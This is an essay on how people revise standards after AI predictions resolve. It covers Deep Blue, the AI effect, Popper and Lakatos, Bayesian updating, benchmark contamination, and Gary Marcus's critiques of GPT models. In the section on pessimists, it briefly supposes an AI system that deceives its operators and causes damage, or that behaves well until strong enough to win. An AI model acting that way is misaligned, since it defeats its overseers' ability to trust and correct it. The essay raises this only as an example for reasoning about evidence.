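# Moving the goalposts after predictions about AI come due

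## Predictions about AI and the standards that change after they resolve

When forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) resolve, people disagree about what the results show. A forecaster who was wrong may decide that the predicted event was a poor sign of what people cared about. That conclusion is sometimes correct and teaches people something, but at other times it is only an excuse for a wrong forecast. People have argued about how to tell these cases apart for nearly as long as AI research has existed.

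Computer chess is the usual example. The West has long seen chess as the "pinnacle of intellectual activity", according to the Computer History Museum, and some founders of AI research went further. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1983 account of young researchers in the 1950s and 60s who believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have got to the core of human intellectual behavior. On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a widely watched six-game match (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). Few people concluded that general intelligence had arrived. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, an essay for the New York Times, noted that many commentators were rushing to assure the public that the machine was not really intelligent and that its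 win had no bearing on the future of AI. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), some people did hail the win as the first step of an AI revolution, but that is a much weaker claim than the early researchers had made.

One can read this as evasion, since people threw out the test once a machine had passed it. Claude Shannon predicted the choice 47 years earlier in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), where he wrote that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanized or to "further restrict our concept" of it. Most restricted the concept. McDermott thought that one popular way of doing so was a bad argument. Commentators said that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence will build it out of small operations that are not themselves intelligent,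 including those of neurons. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. The grandmaster doesn't notice the comparing, so people call it insight, while a computer that visibly does the same thing seems to be using a trick. If an ability stops counting as intelligence once its workings are visible, no machine could ever qualify, and neither could a brain that somebody understood.

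The other reading is that people learned something about chess. They had taken good chess as a sign of intelligence because they assumed that calculation alone could not produce it. Shannon counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which makes roughly $10^3$ possibilities for a move and its reply, and with 40 such pairs in a game, about $10^{120}$ variations. A machine that checked one per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Perfect play by exhaustive search is therefore impossible, though a shorter search might still play well. Shannon nevertheless expected brute force to produce a weak player at best, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025).

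Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions a second. Richard Korf's *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) traces its main method to ideas from the 1950s: look some moves ahead, score the resulting positions with a rough formula, assume that the opponent will always pick the most damaging reply, and skip lines that cannot change the choice. With enough hardware, this method could produce championship chess without general intelligence. That disappointed John McCarthy, a founder of AI. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) reports his complaint that the win was mostly a matter of computing power. In a book review reproduced on the SWI-Prolog website, he wrote that people's need to use many millions of times as much computing as a human player requires for such play showed how poorly they understood AI.

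The second reading looks right about general intelligence. Deep Blue could win at chess but, as McDermott pointed out, couldn't recognize a chess piece or chat about the game it had just won, so it was plainly not generally intelligent. The stronger claim, that it had no intelligence of any sort, is much more doubtful, and McDermott himself concluded that it had "a little bit".

### Two groups, one charge

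Critics accuse two groups with little else in common of moving the goalposts. *Capability skeptics* hold that current AI methods lack some important ability and will continue to lack it. Their critics complain that whenever a machine meets the skeptics' standard, the skeptics raise it. *Risk pessimists* hold that advanced AI, if developers build it with present methods, will probably end in catastrophe. When AI systems behave acceptably where one might have expected harm (a *benign outcome*), pessimists answer that their theory never predicted trouble at this stage, and critics ask what evidence would ever count against it.

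The skeptic's predictions are easier to check than the pessimist's. If a skeptic names a task that AI won't be able to do, the prediction fails as soon as an AI does it. The pessimist's central forecast is a disaster that would leave few people able to check it, and years without a disaster don't rule one out later. It can therefore be checked only through smaller predictions about what happens before then.

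A prediction *resolves* when somebody can mark it true or false. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess forecast resolved in 1967, and it was false. The music forecast is harder to mark because it doesn't specify which critics, how many of them, or how much value is considerable. It lacked *resolution criteria*, which are terms written in advance that define what would make the prediction true or false.

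Chess was also a *proxy test*, a task that people use as a sign of a deeper ability they cannot measure directly. Researchers since the mid-1960s have called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly used in genetics. According to the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, they seem to have meant that a simple and familiar thing can yield knowledge about more complex ones. Good resolution criteria are not enough for a proxy test, because everyone can agree that Kasparov lost and still disagree about whether beating him is a sign of intelligence.

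That gap leaves room for a *goalpost shift*, in which someone who knows the result changes what it was supposed to show, without admitting the change or giving an independent reason for it. A *justified revision* is an open change of standard, made for a reason that does not depend on disliking the result. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machine intelligence would take off explosively in 1978. Muehlhauser found that by 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Good did not move the goalposts, because he changed his forecast before it came due.

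McDermott's essay begins with a clear admission that he was wrong. After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, McDermott had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. He then called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. We would need to know what he had said about breadth before the match to tell whether he had revised his view or had always held it. It is even harder to judge whether a reason for changing a standard is independent of the result. "Brute force turned out to be enough" is a good reason, but fewer people would probably have looked for it if the machine had lost.

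### Where the AI effect comes from

The *AI effect* is the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) pairs it with the ELIZA effect, the readiness to imagine intelligence in a program that has little. The paper also finds a forerunner of the AI effect in Alan Turing's remark that people have little temptation to see intelligence in a thing whose behavior they can explain and predict. The usual citations are to Pamela McCorduck, Rodney Brooks and Larry Tesler, whose statements describe slightly different things.

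The blog Daring Fireball (2016) quotes McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, as saying that every time somebody figured out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" objected that this was not thinking. She describes the critics as a group, and does not claim that those who objected after the checkers program had earlier named checkers as proof of thought.

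Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quotes the MIT researcher Brooks on what happens when people understand something: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". The phrase "boring old computing", which comes next, is the magazine's own. The column already uses the name "AI effect" and describes it as moving the goalposts, but its examples are products such as handwriting recognition, which people stopped calling AI once they worked. People could have changed the label without changing their opinions about minds.

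Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made famous the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, calling it Tesler's Theorem after the computer scientist. In *CV*, on his own website, Tesler objected that he had really said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The famous version is a joke about a research field whose solved problems stop counting as AI, but Tesler's is about human vanity. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. The distinction is worth keeping, though the evidence for his wording is his own recollection.

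In his paper, Korf complained that successful branches of AI, especially expert systems, had split off and dropped the AI label, leaving the field with its failures. His main example was IBM's website, which answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used AI. Korf was writing before the May 1997 match, so this denial cannot have been a reaction to Deep Blue's win, though it looks like a clear case of the AI effect. He attributed it to marketing. The AI label had acquired a bad reputation, partly because people had been promising a chess champion within ten years almost continuously since 1960.

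Joseph Weizenbaum, who later wrote the chatbot ELIZA, gave an older version of this idea with the opposite moral. He opened a short article on a program for the board game gomoku with a passage, reprinted in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), about an observer who works out how a program operates, feels a little fooled, and calls the behavior he had thought intelligent "merely mechanical". In Tesler's account such a person is protecting human pride, whereas in Weizenbaum's he has recognized a deliberate illusion. The programmer had set out to fool him, and success could be measured by how many people stayed fooled and for how long. We therefore cannot tell from a changed verdict alone whether the person was prejudiced or had recovered from an illusion. These accounts are also the impressions of observers and insiders, not results from experiments on the effect.

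### A person, a crowd and a field

Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires two statements from that person, one from before the result and one from after. The early statement needs checking at its source. Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do is often cited as AI hype. Muehlhauser read it in context and found it less sweeping than it sounds, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in many kinds of work. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

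Public opinion can appear to shift even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that before a machine plays a chess match, 60 of 100 commentators believe that winning at chess takes general intelligence and 40 don't. The machine wins, the 60 stop commenting, and the 40 write columns. A newspaper reader sees opinion go from mostly accepting this claim to entirely rejecting it, although nobody published anything dishonest.

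Something similar happened with chess, on which AI's own founders had staked the most. In 1997, David Gelernter was among those who most firmly denied that playing chess well showed a machine had a mind. He wrote *How Hard Is Chess*, a column for TIME, before the last game, when he already thought a machine victory was a matter of time. He argued that when a calculator adds, people conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, and that they should conclude the same about chess. He also held that computers as we know them would never have minds, whatever feats they performed. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* makes a similar argument: computers do whatever people know how to order them to do, so critics can keep denying that they think, however many feats they perform. These arguments don't show either writer moving a goalpost, because neither had set one, but they also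 mean that no performance could ever count against their views. Gelernter did write of activities that "we thought" only minds could do, but that "we" confuses matters by grouping the founders of AI with people who never believed it.

The same caution applies to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011), which observes that arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving all fell out of use as indicators of intelligence once machines outdid people at them. The paper describes a drift in consensus, and it also notes that people tend to disagree about how to define intelligence.

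Researchers routinely retire tests of AI. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues published the Winograd schema challenge, a set of questions that require common sense. For example, if the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big, what is too big? People find this easy, but machines at the time did badly. By 2020, Pothos and Widdows report, several systems had dealt with the challenge. François Chollet had meanwhile proposed a set of grid puzzles called ARC. AI systems improved rapidly on those too, and harder versions followed. A test that every system passes can't be used to tell which is better, so researchers write a new one made up of things that current machines can't do. Replacing tests this way will look like moving the goalposts even if nobody claimed that passing one amounted to intelligence. Pothos and Widdows allow that a critic could call the process rigging the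 game to keep a feeling of superiority, or that it could simply reflect a growing understanding of what intelligence is. For any particular test, the answer depends on what people said it would prove. Someone who promised that the old test would settle the matter, then adopts the new one without mentioning that promise, has moved the goalposts.

### What an outsider has to go on

*Outsiders*, readers who cannot judge the technical arguments and must decide whom to trust by other signs, have the most to lose when standards change after a prediction resolves. They cannot work out whether Deep Blue's kind of search deserves to be called thinking, and even the professionals McDermott, Gelernter and McCarthy gave different accounts of what the machine's play amounted to. Checking past predictions is one of the few ways to test an expert without expertise, because anyone can look up what the expert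 said would happen and who won the match.

Moving the goalposts makes an expert's track record a poor test, because an expert who reinterprets every miss ends up with a record that has no misses. Honest revisions also cause a problem. The reasons for them are usually technical, so outsiders must weigh the sort of argument that checking the record was supposed to let them avoid. Chess was an easier case, since anyone can see that a machine that can't pick up a pawn is narrow. Even there, a reader can check McDermott's forecast of "many years" against a calendar, but not his view that the essence of intelligence is breadth.

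## When changing a standard is justified

Scientists also keep theories after a prediction has failed, and some of them have been right to. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over when this is legitimate. They were thinking of planets and atoms, but the same difficulty arose after computers beat the best human chess players. People who know an unwelcome result can nearly always find a reason to discount it, and some of those reasons are good.

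### Popper and the price of a rescue

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced his interest in the problem to Vienna in 1919, where he worked with the psychologist Alfred Adler. When Popper described a child's case that didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. He objected that Adler's theory could fit any case, such as a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it or a man who dies trying to save the child. According to the theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while the second needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue.

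In the same year, Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun would bend their light and make them appear slightly out of place. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that people without the theory would have expected a different result.

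When such a risky prediction fails, the theory's supporters can still save it by adding an assumption *ad hoc* (for this purpose only), or by reinterpreting the theory so that it no longer implies the failed prediction. Popper thought this was always possible, but that it destroyed, or at least lowered, the theory's scientific status. His example was Marxism, whose early predictions about the coming social revolution were testable and turned out false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. To prevent this, Popper wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, much as resolution criteria specify beforehand what would make a forecast wrong.

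Karl Popper did not think untestable theories were worthless, and he expected much of what Freud and Adler had noticed to prove important. A pessimist's theory that makes no risky predictions about the next few years may still be true, but the events of those years can't be evidence for it.

Bad rescues are harder to identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Popper later called a conjecture ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, which had little to recommend it except that it removed the difficulty.

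One set of photographs of the eclipse, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to refute Einstein, and the astronomers discarded it on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Although this looks like the behavior Popper warned against, the philosopher Deborah Mayo defends it because the claim about the mirror had passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it had been false. Another philosopher, Hudson, replies that there were legitimate reasons to doubt that the photographs were unreliable. But they are arguing about a mirror, which people can examine without first deciding whether Einstein was right. A reason found only after a bad result can therefore still be sound, as long as it could have turned out to be false.

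### Lakatos and the weight of chlorine

Imre Lakatos thought that scientists who dropped every refuted theory would have none left, since all theories are "born refuted". His example in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) was Prout's theory that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so that atomic weights must be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. The chemist Stas then measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.5.

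This contradicts Prout only if the sample was a pure element, and chemists called a sample "pure" when it had been through every purifying procedure they knew. A follower of Prout who answered that the chlorine wasn't really pure would have sounded as if he were making excuses, but he would have been right. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which the chemical methods of the time couldn't separate.

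Lakatos thought that experiments normally show that several beliefs can't all be true, and that people must choose which to give up. Likewise, when a machine passes a reasoning test, a skeptic can't consistently believe that the machine passed fairly, that only something able to reason could pass, and that this machine can't reason. The critics expect him to give up the last belief, but he could give up one of the others instead without contradicting himself.

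To stop this from becoming a license to believe anything, Lakatos judged a series of theories over time. A change is *progressive* if the new version rules out more than the old one did and some of its new predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if it removes the contradiction only by redescribing things, so that the theory now commits its supporters to less. As an example of a change Popper would forbid, Lakatos gave the claim that all bodies are Newtonian "except for seventeen anomalous ones". Lakatos himself allowed lists of exceptions, as long as scientists kept treating the exceptions as problems to solve.

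Suppose a skeptic who believed that machines can't reason has just watched one pass a reasoning test. If he now believes that machines can't reason except on tests of that type, he has weakened his claim. If he believes that the machine matched familiar patterns, and so will fail when the questions are rewritten with unfamiliar objects, he has made a riskier claim than before, and anyone can test it. Similarly, a pessimist can either expect trouble at some later time or specify what will happen before it.

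The weakness of this standard is that it has no time limit. Lakatos agreed with Popper that scientists need some stubbornness, because if they gave up a theory too early they would never learn what it could do. He also held that a refutation doesn't eliminate a theory until a better one is available. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, but they didn't reject the theory until they had Einstein's. Prout's followers had to wait decades. When a prediction fails, nobody can yet be certain whether the excuse will turn out like Prout's chlorine or like phlogiston.

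### Predicting a fact and accommodating it

Both philosophers assumed that a theory deserves more credit when it predicts a fact than when its supporters adjust it to fit the fact afterwards, which is called *accommodation*. It isn't obvious why the order should matter, since the theory and the fact are the same in either case.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two people predicting coin tosses. One watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. The other writes down all 100 results before anybody tosses the coin, gets the first 99 right, and also has heads for the last. Most people would trust the second person far more, although both are now making the same prediction from the same record. Maher argues that the second person is much more likely to have a reliable method,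 because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is $(1/2)^{99}$. The early predictions support heads on the last toss only because they are evidence that the predictor is reliable.

John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds are what make it more credible. If the hypothesis was only a guess, happening to come before the data adds nothing to its value.

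Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, took a position in between. Data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly has usually fitted the errors too, and it will do badly on new data. This is *overfitting*. Accommodation is a bad method, they suggested, only when it has no safeguard against overfitting. One safeguard is a score that rewards fit and charges for flexibility:

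$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters that the theorist can adjust. A skeptic who adds an exception each time a machine succeeds is in effect raising $k$. He fits the past perfectly and gives little guidance about the next machine.

They imagined two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on some of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it first. If we can inspect both theories and compute their scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. If we can't, Penny's success is a reason to think she didn't overfit, and we should expect her theory to do better than Annie's in future. Similarly, an expert can examine a skeptic's new theory on its merits and may be entitled to ignore when the skeptic thought of it. Outsiders can't examine it that way, so they have good reason to care whether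 the skeptic thought of it before or after the results came in.

Roger White goes further, in an argument also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He compares a theorist to an archer. If her theory fits the data, that is some evidence that her way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit them. White thinks this matters even to fully informed experts, because nobody can fully tell how reliable their own methods of reasoning are. His view is a minority one. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, reports wide acceptance of the idea that prediction is a symptom of other virtues, and wide criticism of the idea that it is better in itself.

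Dellsén also points out an advantage of accommodation, which is that scientists can't have faked data to suit a hypothesis they hadn't yet thought of. Once they have announced a prediction, they have a motive to manipulate or invent data that support it. The main worry with AI forecasts is milder than outright fraud. Someone who has publicly predicted an AI accident has a motive to classify an ambiguous event as one.

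None of these views excuses concealment. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, quotes Gardner as saying that lying about whether one predicted or accommodated a result is "akin to fabricating experimental results". The same applies to a skeptic who lets people think he had always doubted a test.

### What a passed test should do to a skeptic

Some arithmetic shows how much discounting is reasonable. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 that an AI system has "general reasoning", and thinks that a system with it would pass a certain test with probability 0.9. How far a pass should move them depends on $r$, the chance that a system *without* general reasoning would pass anyway. By Bayes' theorem,

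$$P(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times r}$$

If $r$ is 0.05, this comes to 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82. If $r$ is 0.6, it comes to 0.18/0.66, or about 0.27. The *likelihood ratio*, how many times more likely a pass is with general reasoning than without it, falls from 18 to 1.5. Much of the argument over Deep Blue was in effect about how large $r$ is for chess.

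Someone who couldn't decide beforehand between the two values might give them even odds. Their $r$ is then the average, 0.325, and a pass should take them to 0.18/0.44, or about 0.41. This is lower than 0.55, the approximate midpoint of 0.82 and 0.27, because the pass is also evidence about the test. The overall chance of a pass is 0.66 if the test is easy to pass without reasoning and only 0.22 if it is hard, so a pass raises the probability that the test was the easy kind from 0.5 to 0.75. This person would be correct to say "Maybe this test was easier than we thought", even though it sounds like the start of a goalpost shift.

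It is correct only for someone who already had the doubt. A person who was 95 percent sure that $r$ was 0.05 should end at about 0.74. If they announce 0.27, they are reasoning as though they had been certain that the test was easy.

The calculation requires the probabilities from before the result, but people usually try to work them out afterwards. Philosophers call a formal version of this difficulty the problem of old evidence. Once somebody knows a fact, its probability is 1, and by the usual formula it can no longer support anything. Colin Howson's solution was to use the probabilities one would have had without knowing the fact. This works in theory, but in practice a skeptic who has just lost an argument has to reconstruct, fairly, how impressed he would have been a year ago. A text dated before the result is much better evidence of those earlier probabilities.

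Real discoveries about the test, like the discovery of the damaged mirror, are different. If somebody finds the test questions in the system's training data, $r$ goes up for everybody, including people who had been confident in the test.

### What a quiet period should do to a pessimist

Pessimists face a different constraint, which follows from the basic rules of probability. The average of the beliefs they might hold after a test, weighted by the chance of reaching each one, must equal what they believe now. If the average were higher, they would already expect the evidence to persuade them, and they should raise their belief today. The undecided skeptic satisfies this rule. He has a 0.44 chance of seeing a pass and rising to 0.41, and a 0.56 chance of seeing a failure and dropping to about 0.04, which averages to the 0.2 he started with.

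Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5. She sees a 0.3 chance of a warning incident in the coming period, say an AI system that deceives its operators and does real damage, and she would go up to 0.6 if it happened. Call her belief after a quiet period $x$. Then

$$0.5 = 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times x$$

which makes $x$ about 0.46. If incidents would count for her theory, their absence has to count against it. Should she stay at 0.5 after a quiet period, she has made a mistake in arithmetic, however compatible the quiet is with her theory.

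The fall can be very small. If the incident had a chance of only 0.01 and would raise her confidence to 0.9, a quiet period would lower it to about 0.496, and she could fairly complain that critics were exaggerating the change. But small falls add up. With the original numbers, five quiet periods in a row would lower her confidence to about 0.30, provided each was a fresh test of the theory.

She may deny that they were fresh tests. Perhaps today's systems are too weak to cause that sort of trouble whether or not the theory is true, so incidents are equally likely either way. This position is coherent, and it means that the quiet doesn't count against her theory, but also that an incident at this stage wouldn't support it. Or she may hold that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Good behavior might then count slightly in favor of her theory, but early bad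 behavior would have to count against it. Adler's position is incoherent because it treats incidents as confirming the theory but doesn't count quiet against it. By the same reasoning, optimists who find a calm year reassuring have to find an incident alarming.

People don't agree on the values of these probabilities, so the calculations can't settle who is right about catastrophe. But they can help outsiders judge whether a person treated good news and bad news as the same kind of evidence.

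### Good reasons to drop a test

Several discoveries about a test do raise $r$. The simplest is *data contamination*. If developers have trained a system on questions from the test, it may be repeating answers from memory. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, discuss FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned. OpenAI paid for it, and the two organizations kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. This was a bad arrangement for a test that was supposed to inform the public, but it shows only that OpenAI had an opportunity to cheat. A skeptic could reasonably raise $r$ a little because of it, but not to anywhere near 1.

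Developers can get much the same effect without a leak by choosing training examples that closely resemble a test's questions. Branford and Kraft mention suspicions of this kind about SWE-Bench, a test of programming. Accusations of contamination or tailoring are valuable because they can be tested. If they are right, the system's score should drop on new questions of the same type and difficulty. A skeptic who makes the accusation but takes no interest in how the system does on new questions is not using it as Lakatos would want.

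Even on fresh questions, a system may do well by using a narrow shortcut. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the example of Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, where winning programs are often so specialized for the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. He argues that developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, and he uses this to answer the accusation that AI's critics keep moving the goalposts. No human is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it, and we are right to be impressed. A chess program may have acquired its skill in an entirely different way. In the terms used above, $r$ is low for people and high for machines, and the early researchers assumed the human value also applied to machines.

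This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on disliking Deep Blue's win, but it is dangerously general. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire a broad range of new skills. Someone who stopped there could dismiss every future result without further thought. Chollet went on to create the ARC puzzles as an attempt to test that ability.

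The broadest complaint is weak *construct validity*, meaning that there is little reason to think a test measures the ability it is named after. Branford and Kraft cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 tests for language models. More than half relied on a contested definition of the ability or didn't define it at all, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Branford and Kraft infer that many such tests are "largely useless". That goes too far, since a test can work even if its designers never wrote down why. But the findings do justify caution about both passes and failures. A test too vague to show that machines can reason is also too vague to show that they can't, so a skeptic who cited it when machines failed isn't justified in rejecting it as vague only after one passes.

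The trouble is worst with broad terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on learning efficiency or a human-style profile of mental abilities did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labor. He did the scoring alone, and the systems have changed since. But the comparison shows how easily a person could change sides without new facts, by switching from one respectable definition to another. He therefore also asks who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who is allowed to revise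 it. Those questions are worth asking of both an AI company that announces AGI and a critic whose reputation depends on AGI never arriving.

### Five questions to ask of each case

1. Is it the same person, and not merely someone on the same side?
2. Is there a dated earlier text? Without one, we depend on somebody's memory of what they used to think, and they are remembering it with the result in view.
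3. Were its terms met? If a machine passes an easier version of the test, or passes it after the deadline, the original forecast may still be right and its author has nothing to explain.
4. Did the person hold the new standard before the result, or does something independent of the result support it? An earlier statement of the same doubt is the best evidence. A leaked set of test questions will also do, even if it turns up later.
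5. Does the new standard risk failure by a date? Someone who names the next test and the year has accepted one loss and staked something on the next round. A "no" here doesn't prove bad faith, because Prout's defenders couldn't have said when chemistry would catch up with them. But it leaves an outsider with no way of telling them apart from the defenders of phlogiston.

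## The public record of capability skeptics

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI researchers to alchemists. Herbert Simon had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. Dreyfus pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best-known programs. He argued that a good human player senses which part of the board matters before working through any moves, whereas a machine has to count out the moves, and there are too many to count.

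In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. Seymour Papert, also of MIT, wrote a long and gleeful rebuttal of Dreyfus in 1968, and people said that Dreyfus had declared chess beyond computers and then lost to one. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965.

He had a point, since a true statement about 1965 doesn't become false in 1967. He was also right about Simon's forecast. But his explanation gave readers good reason to think he was making a prediction, and he never said how well a machine that counts moves might one day play. We can't judge whether his terms were met, because he hadn't set any. He didn't move the goalposts, but he could sound as if he were making a bold forecast without risking being wrong.

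In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that there would be no chess programs that could beat everyone. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might tell you that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an airplane flies without flapping its wings.

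He therefore gave up his old standard in public, more than a year before Deep Blue won a match. His reason also holds up, because anyone can check that Deep Blue plays by search and can't discuss poetry. But he didn't name another task and a date.

### Marcus and the language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, has left an unusually long and well-dated record. In January 2020, The Gradient published his *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in which he gave GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, unfinished passages to complete. In its completions, two trophies plus one more made five, four plates with one cookie on each held 24 cookies, and someone who grew up in Cleveland spoke fluent Spanish. The model got about 20.6 percent right on a small benchmark Marcus had created.

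Marcus concluded from these mistakes that the system had no idea what it was talking about. He described GPT-2 as an experiment in whether a machine could learn to understand from text with almost no built-in knowledge. He wrote that the experiment had "so far" failed, and called this "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches."

OpenAI invested in a bigger version of the same approach, GPT-3, which came out within months and handled many of Marcus's prompts. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote new ones, and *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) again concluded that the model didn't understand the world. By 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander saw a pattern in which a critic finds a trivial task that a model fails and says the task takes real intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic finds another. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander predicted that making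 models bigger would keep fixing such mistakes. He tried six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 on its newest version, which got four right.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus granted that several of his examples no longer made models fail. "The overall goalposts have remained the same," he wrote, pointing to the ones in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis. The prompts were samples of kinds of reasoning (physical, social, biological and so on) that he expected to stay hard for models of this type.

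Marcus and Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's method. He had retested only the failures, so he could see improvement but not decline. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 examples and recorded 40 successes (50 percent), compared with 71 in 157 runs (45 percent) in the original experiment. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered that six frogs on a log, minus two, plus three, make seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

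Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Imagine a model that gives a right answer half the time at random and never improves. If you collect six of its failures and run them again, you should expect about three to come out right, and the chance of four or more is

$$\frac{15 + 6 + 1}{64} \approx 0.34$$

GPT-3 wasn't really tossing coins, but four out of six is weak evidence of progress, and Davis and Marcus were right to object.

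A year later, the same calculation counted against the skeptics. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved all fifteen problems it was given from those that earlier models had failed. Under the coin-tossing model, that would happen about once in 33,000 tries. Readers suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the questions, which were widely available online. One reader replied that he had reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well. Another noticed that the web pages mostly reproduced GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied its training text should have learned the mistakes. Two reworded questions aren't many, but together these replies make it unlikely that training on the questions explains the whole result.

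Marcus is one person with dated texts, and he can fairly say that he always cared more about the kinds of reasoning than about the cookies. He also accepted some risk by offering, in the 2022 essay, to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting full access to GPT-4. He added that if such models ever stopped being weak at understanding the world, "I can retire."

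But Marcus had treated the failures as evidence, and he was slow to treat the successes the same way. If a wrong count of cookies showed that GPT-2 couldn't follow events, a right count from its successor was at least some evidence that the successor could. In 2022 he saw "zero qualitative change". After GPT-4 came out, he complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little about it that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. That complaint was fair, but it concerned a different matter. He also said the model had left him more convinced that the approach was an "off-ramp" from the road to general intelligence. "Lots of failures" was also an easy standard for him to meet, since a system can improve steadily and still fail often. By February 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, was accusing him of being out of date, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things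 it can already do*.

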